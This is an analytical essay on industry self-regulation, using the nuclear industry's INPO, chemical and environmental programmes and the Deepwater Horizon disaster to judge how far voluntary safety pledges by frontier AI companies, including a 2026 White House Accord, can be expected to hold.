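The American nuclear industry is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) uses more than a hundred interviews to describe how INPO changed the industry. The title refers to the utilities' fear that another accident at any plant could end nuclear power for them all.

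INPO sends teams that include experienced plant operators to inspect every plant, and it keeps their reports confidential. Chief executives meet several times a year and must attend when INPO's plant evaluations are on the agenda. The chairman of one utility said he always knew what was happening at his two nuclear reactors but knew less about his coal plants, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Executives involved with INPO credited this private criticism among peers more than fines or federal authority. They had reason to prefer that explanation, but it is also close to what the managerial school would predict.

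Stronger pressures lay behind the criticism. Under a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner must pay a share when an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. Jack Devanney, a writer critical of the nuclear regulator, thinks this shared liability moved the utilities to act, but in 1979 they probably feared new rules and closures more. At the time, the law capped each reactor's share at $5 million per accident, while cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion. The share now exceeds $150 million, which is enough to make an owner care about other companies' plants.

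Devanney notes that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance, which makes membership nearly compulsory. Utilities also own the mutual company that insures their plants against damage, much like the arrangement Trout proposes for AI developers.

The last pressure came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the agency, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. In 1987 the agency closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's managers for years with little effect. While the reactors were idle, INPO took its complaints to the owner's board, and the chief executive and the president both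 left in early 1988.

Every nuclear utility joined INPO at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare with members. Federal rules also became stricter after the accident. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits protest movements and tougher enforcement for whatever safety culture the industry had. Safer plants also made more money, since a reactor that rarely shuts down sells more electricity. American reactors produced less than 60 percent of their potential output in 1980 and nearly 90 percent in 2000. Some of INPO's success may have come from asking for changes that were profitable. INPO and the federal inspectors also both missed severe damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

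The oil industry had no such body when BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers. BP had publicly promised "no accidents, no harm to people and no damage to the environment" and could report that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999. The federal commission on the disaster explained in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) that BP had concentrated on individual injuries such as slips and sprains and neglected the equipment and procedures that prevent explosions. The fall in injuries and spills was therefore little evidence about the risk of a catastrophe. The commission concluded that effective government oversight was necessary but not sufficient to reduce the industry's risks enough.

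The table sets the conditions that helped INPO against the situation of frontier developers.

| Condition in nuclear power | Whether AI has it |
|---|---|
| An accident at one company threatens the others | Partly; Anthropic has told investors that it might |
| The companies hardly compete | No; the utilities had regional monopolies, and state regulators let them recover safety costs from customers |
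| Every company belongs | No; Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and the Chinese developers are outside the White House Accord |
| Each company pays for the others' accidents | No |
| Insurers insist on membership | No |
| Expert inspectors visit every site | Partly; Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in, on different terms |
| A regulator can shut a company's operations | Partly; the European Commission can require a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, but no American agency licenses models |

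The lack of competition among nuclear utilities may be the hardest condition to reproduce. A utility that shut a reactor for repairs didn't lose customers to a neighbouring utility, and it could share what it had learned about pumps and valves without helping a competitor. A frontier AI developer that pauses can lose customers within weeks, and what it learns about making models safe may also help sell them.

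### Promising enough to prevent a law

Responsible Care, Climate Challenge and INPO all began when companies feared new regulation. In 2000, the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett explained the motive with a model in which citizens must spend time and money to campaign for a law. Companies in the model can prevent a campaign by cutting pollution just enough that citizens no longer find campaigning worthwhile.

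An invented example shows how this sets the depth of a promise. Suppose that full safety effort by the companies is worth 100 to the public, that a law would require 60 percent of it, and that a campaign for the law costs 20 and is certain to succeed. The public would gain 60 − 20 = 40 from campaigning if the companies otherwise did nothing. If the companies already deliver 40 percent, the public gains nothing by campaigning, so the companies promise 40 percent and avoid the other 20 that the law would require. If the campaign has only an even chance of success, a promise of 20 percent is enough to prevent it. At a one-in-three chance, the companies needn't promise anything.

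Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which self-regulation leaves companies better off, and the public no worse off, than if the public had fought for a law and won. They also found that toxic releases fell more in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which fits the idea that companies respond to the threat of a law.

The German government made the exchange almost explicit. In 1995 the country's main industry associations promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent from their 1990 level by 2005, and the government signalled that it would not introduce an energy tax. The promise was easier to meet than it looked, because the closure of much of East Germany's industry since 1990 had already reduced emissions. The government introduced an energy tax in 1999 anyway, with reduced rates for manufacturers.

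Voluntary restraint meant to forestall a law works best if it is hard to undo. A factory that has installed pollution controls is unlikely to remove them when a bill fails, but an AI company can rewrite its safety framework the same week. The public should therefore give less weight to an AI pledge made while legislators are debating a bill.

In a 2010 article, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel used data from 1993 to 2003 to study whether American industrial facilities kept their commitments to find and correct their own violations of the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions or already had a poor compliance record.

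### AI pledges under different governments

The governments behind the joint AI pledges had different attitudes to regulation. When the Biden administration announced the 2023 commitments, it also said it was preparing an executive order and would seek legislation. The British co-hosts of the Seoul summit had said they would not rush to regulate, although EU governments gave the AI Act its final approval on the day the Seoul pledges were announced. The Trump administration, which obtained the 2026 Accord, had asked Congress to override state AI laws.

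The texts don't fully fit the idea that companies promise only what the threat of law requires. If they did, the 2023 text would be the deepest and the Accord the shallowest. But the strongest single term, the promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous, comes from Seoul, and the Accord's audits go further than the red-teaming of 2023. The Accord, however, followed a summer of incidents that had already prompted investigations and calls for legislation, so companies had reason to fear a law even under a president who opposed one.

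Companies' later behaviour fits the theory better. Transparency declined after the change of government in Washington, and Anthropic cited the political climate when it dropped its promise to pause. But competition was also intensifying, and three pledges are too few to separate the effects of the two.

Frontier developers still mostly lack the condition that Short and Toffel found most helpful. Nobody inspects them as regularly as environmental agencies inspect factories, and the state and EU laws that could lead to regular checks are new.

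### Whether the studies support the enforcement school

The programmes differ both in how likely someone was to notice a failure and in what happened next.

| Programme | Outside check | Consequence of falling short | Members compared with non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | None | Expulsion, never used | No better, possibly worse |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Audit of management systems | Loss of certification | No measurable change in emissions or accidents |
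| ISO 14001 | Yearly audits | Little from the programme itself; regulators could fine legal breaches | Less time in breach of air rules |
| Climate Challenge | Government review of members' own reports | None | Early joiners cut more; late joiners did not |
| INPO | Inspections by experienced operators | Criticism by peers, trouble with insurers, federal action | No non-members |

The enforcement school can explain most of this. Certification made it more likely that a chemical company falling short would be noticed, but detection deters little when the penalty is close to zero. Sites certified to ISO 14001 already faced penalties under clean air laws, so an audit that uncovered a breach was useful to the owner. INPO had both inspections and severe consequences.

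Other findings don't fit as well. According to a 1999 study that Potoski and Prakash cite, releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell significantly among members of the government's 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut those releases but didn't penalise companies that failed to. Potoski and Prakash also found better compliance in states where regulators were less likely to fine a site for a breach, though they caution that regulators may be lenient where companies already behave well. Short and Toffel's result on explicit threats conflicts with the idea that a larger threat always produces a deeper promise.

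The evidence is also a problem for the managerial school, which would expect help and training to do the most for companies that struggle. Potoski and Prakash report a slightly larger benefit for sites with past breaches, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Short and Toffel found that poor compliers were the least likely to keep their word. Responsible Care offered workshops, shared advice and help for slow members, but it didn't measurably cut their pollution.

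On balance, the studies support the enforcement school's weaker claim, that promises without consequences change the average company very little. They don't test its stronger claim, that larger penalties produce deeper promises, because none of them compares similar programmes with small and large penalties. For the White House Accord, which has no penalties, this suggests that outside auditors will matter more where their findings expose a company to action under another law, such as California's, than where a bad report leads only to a difficult board meeting.
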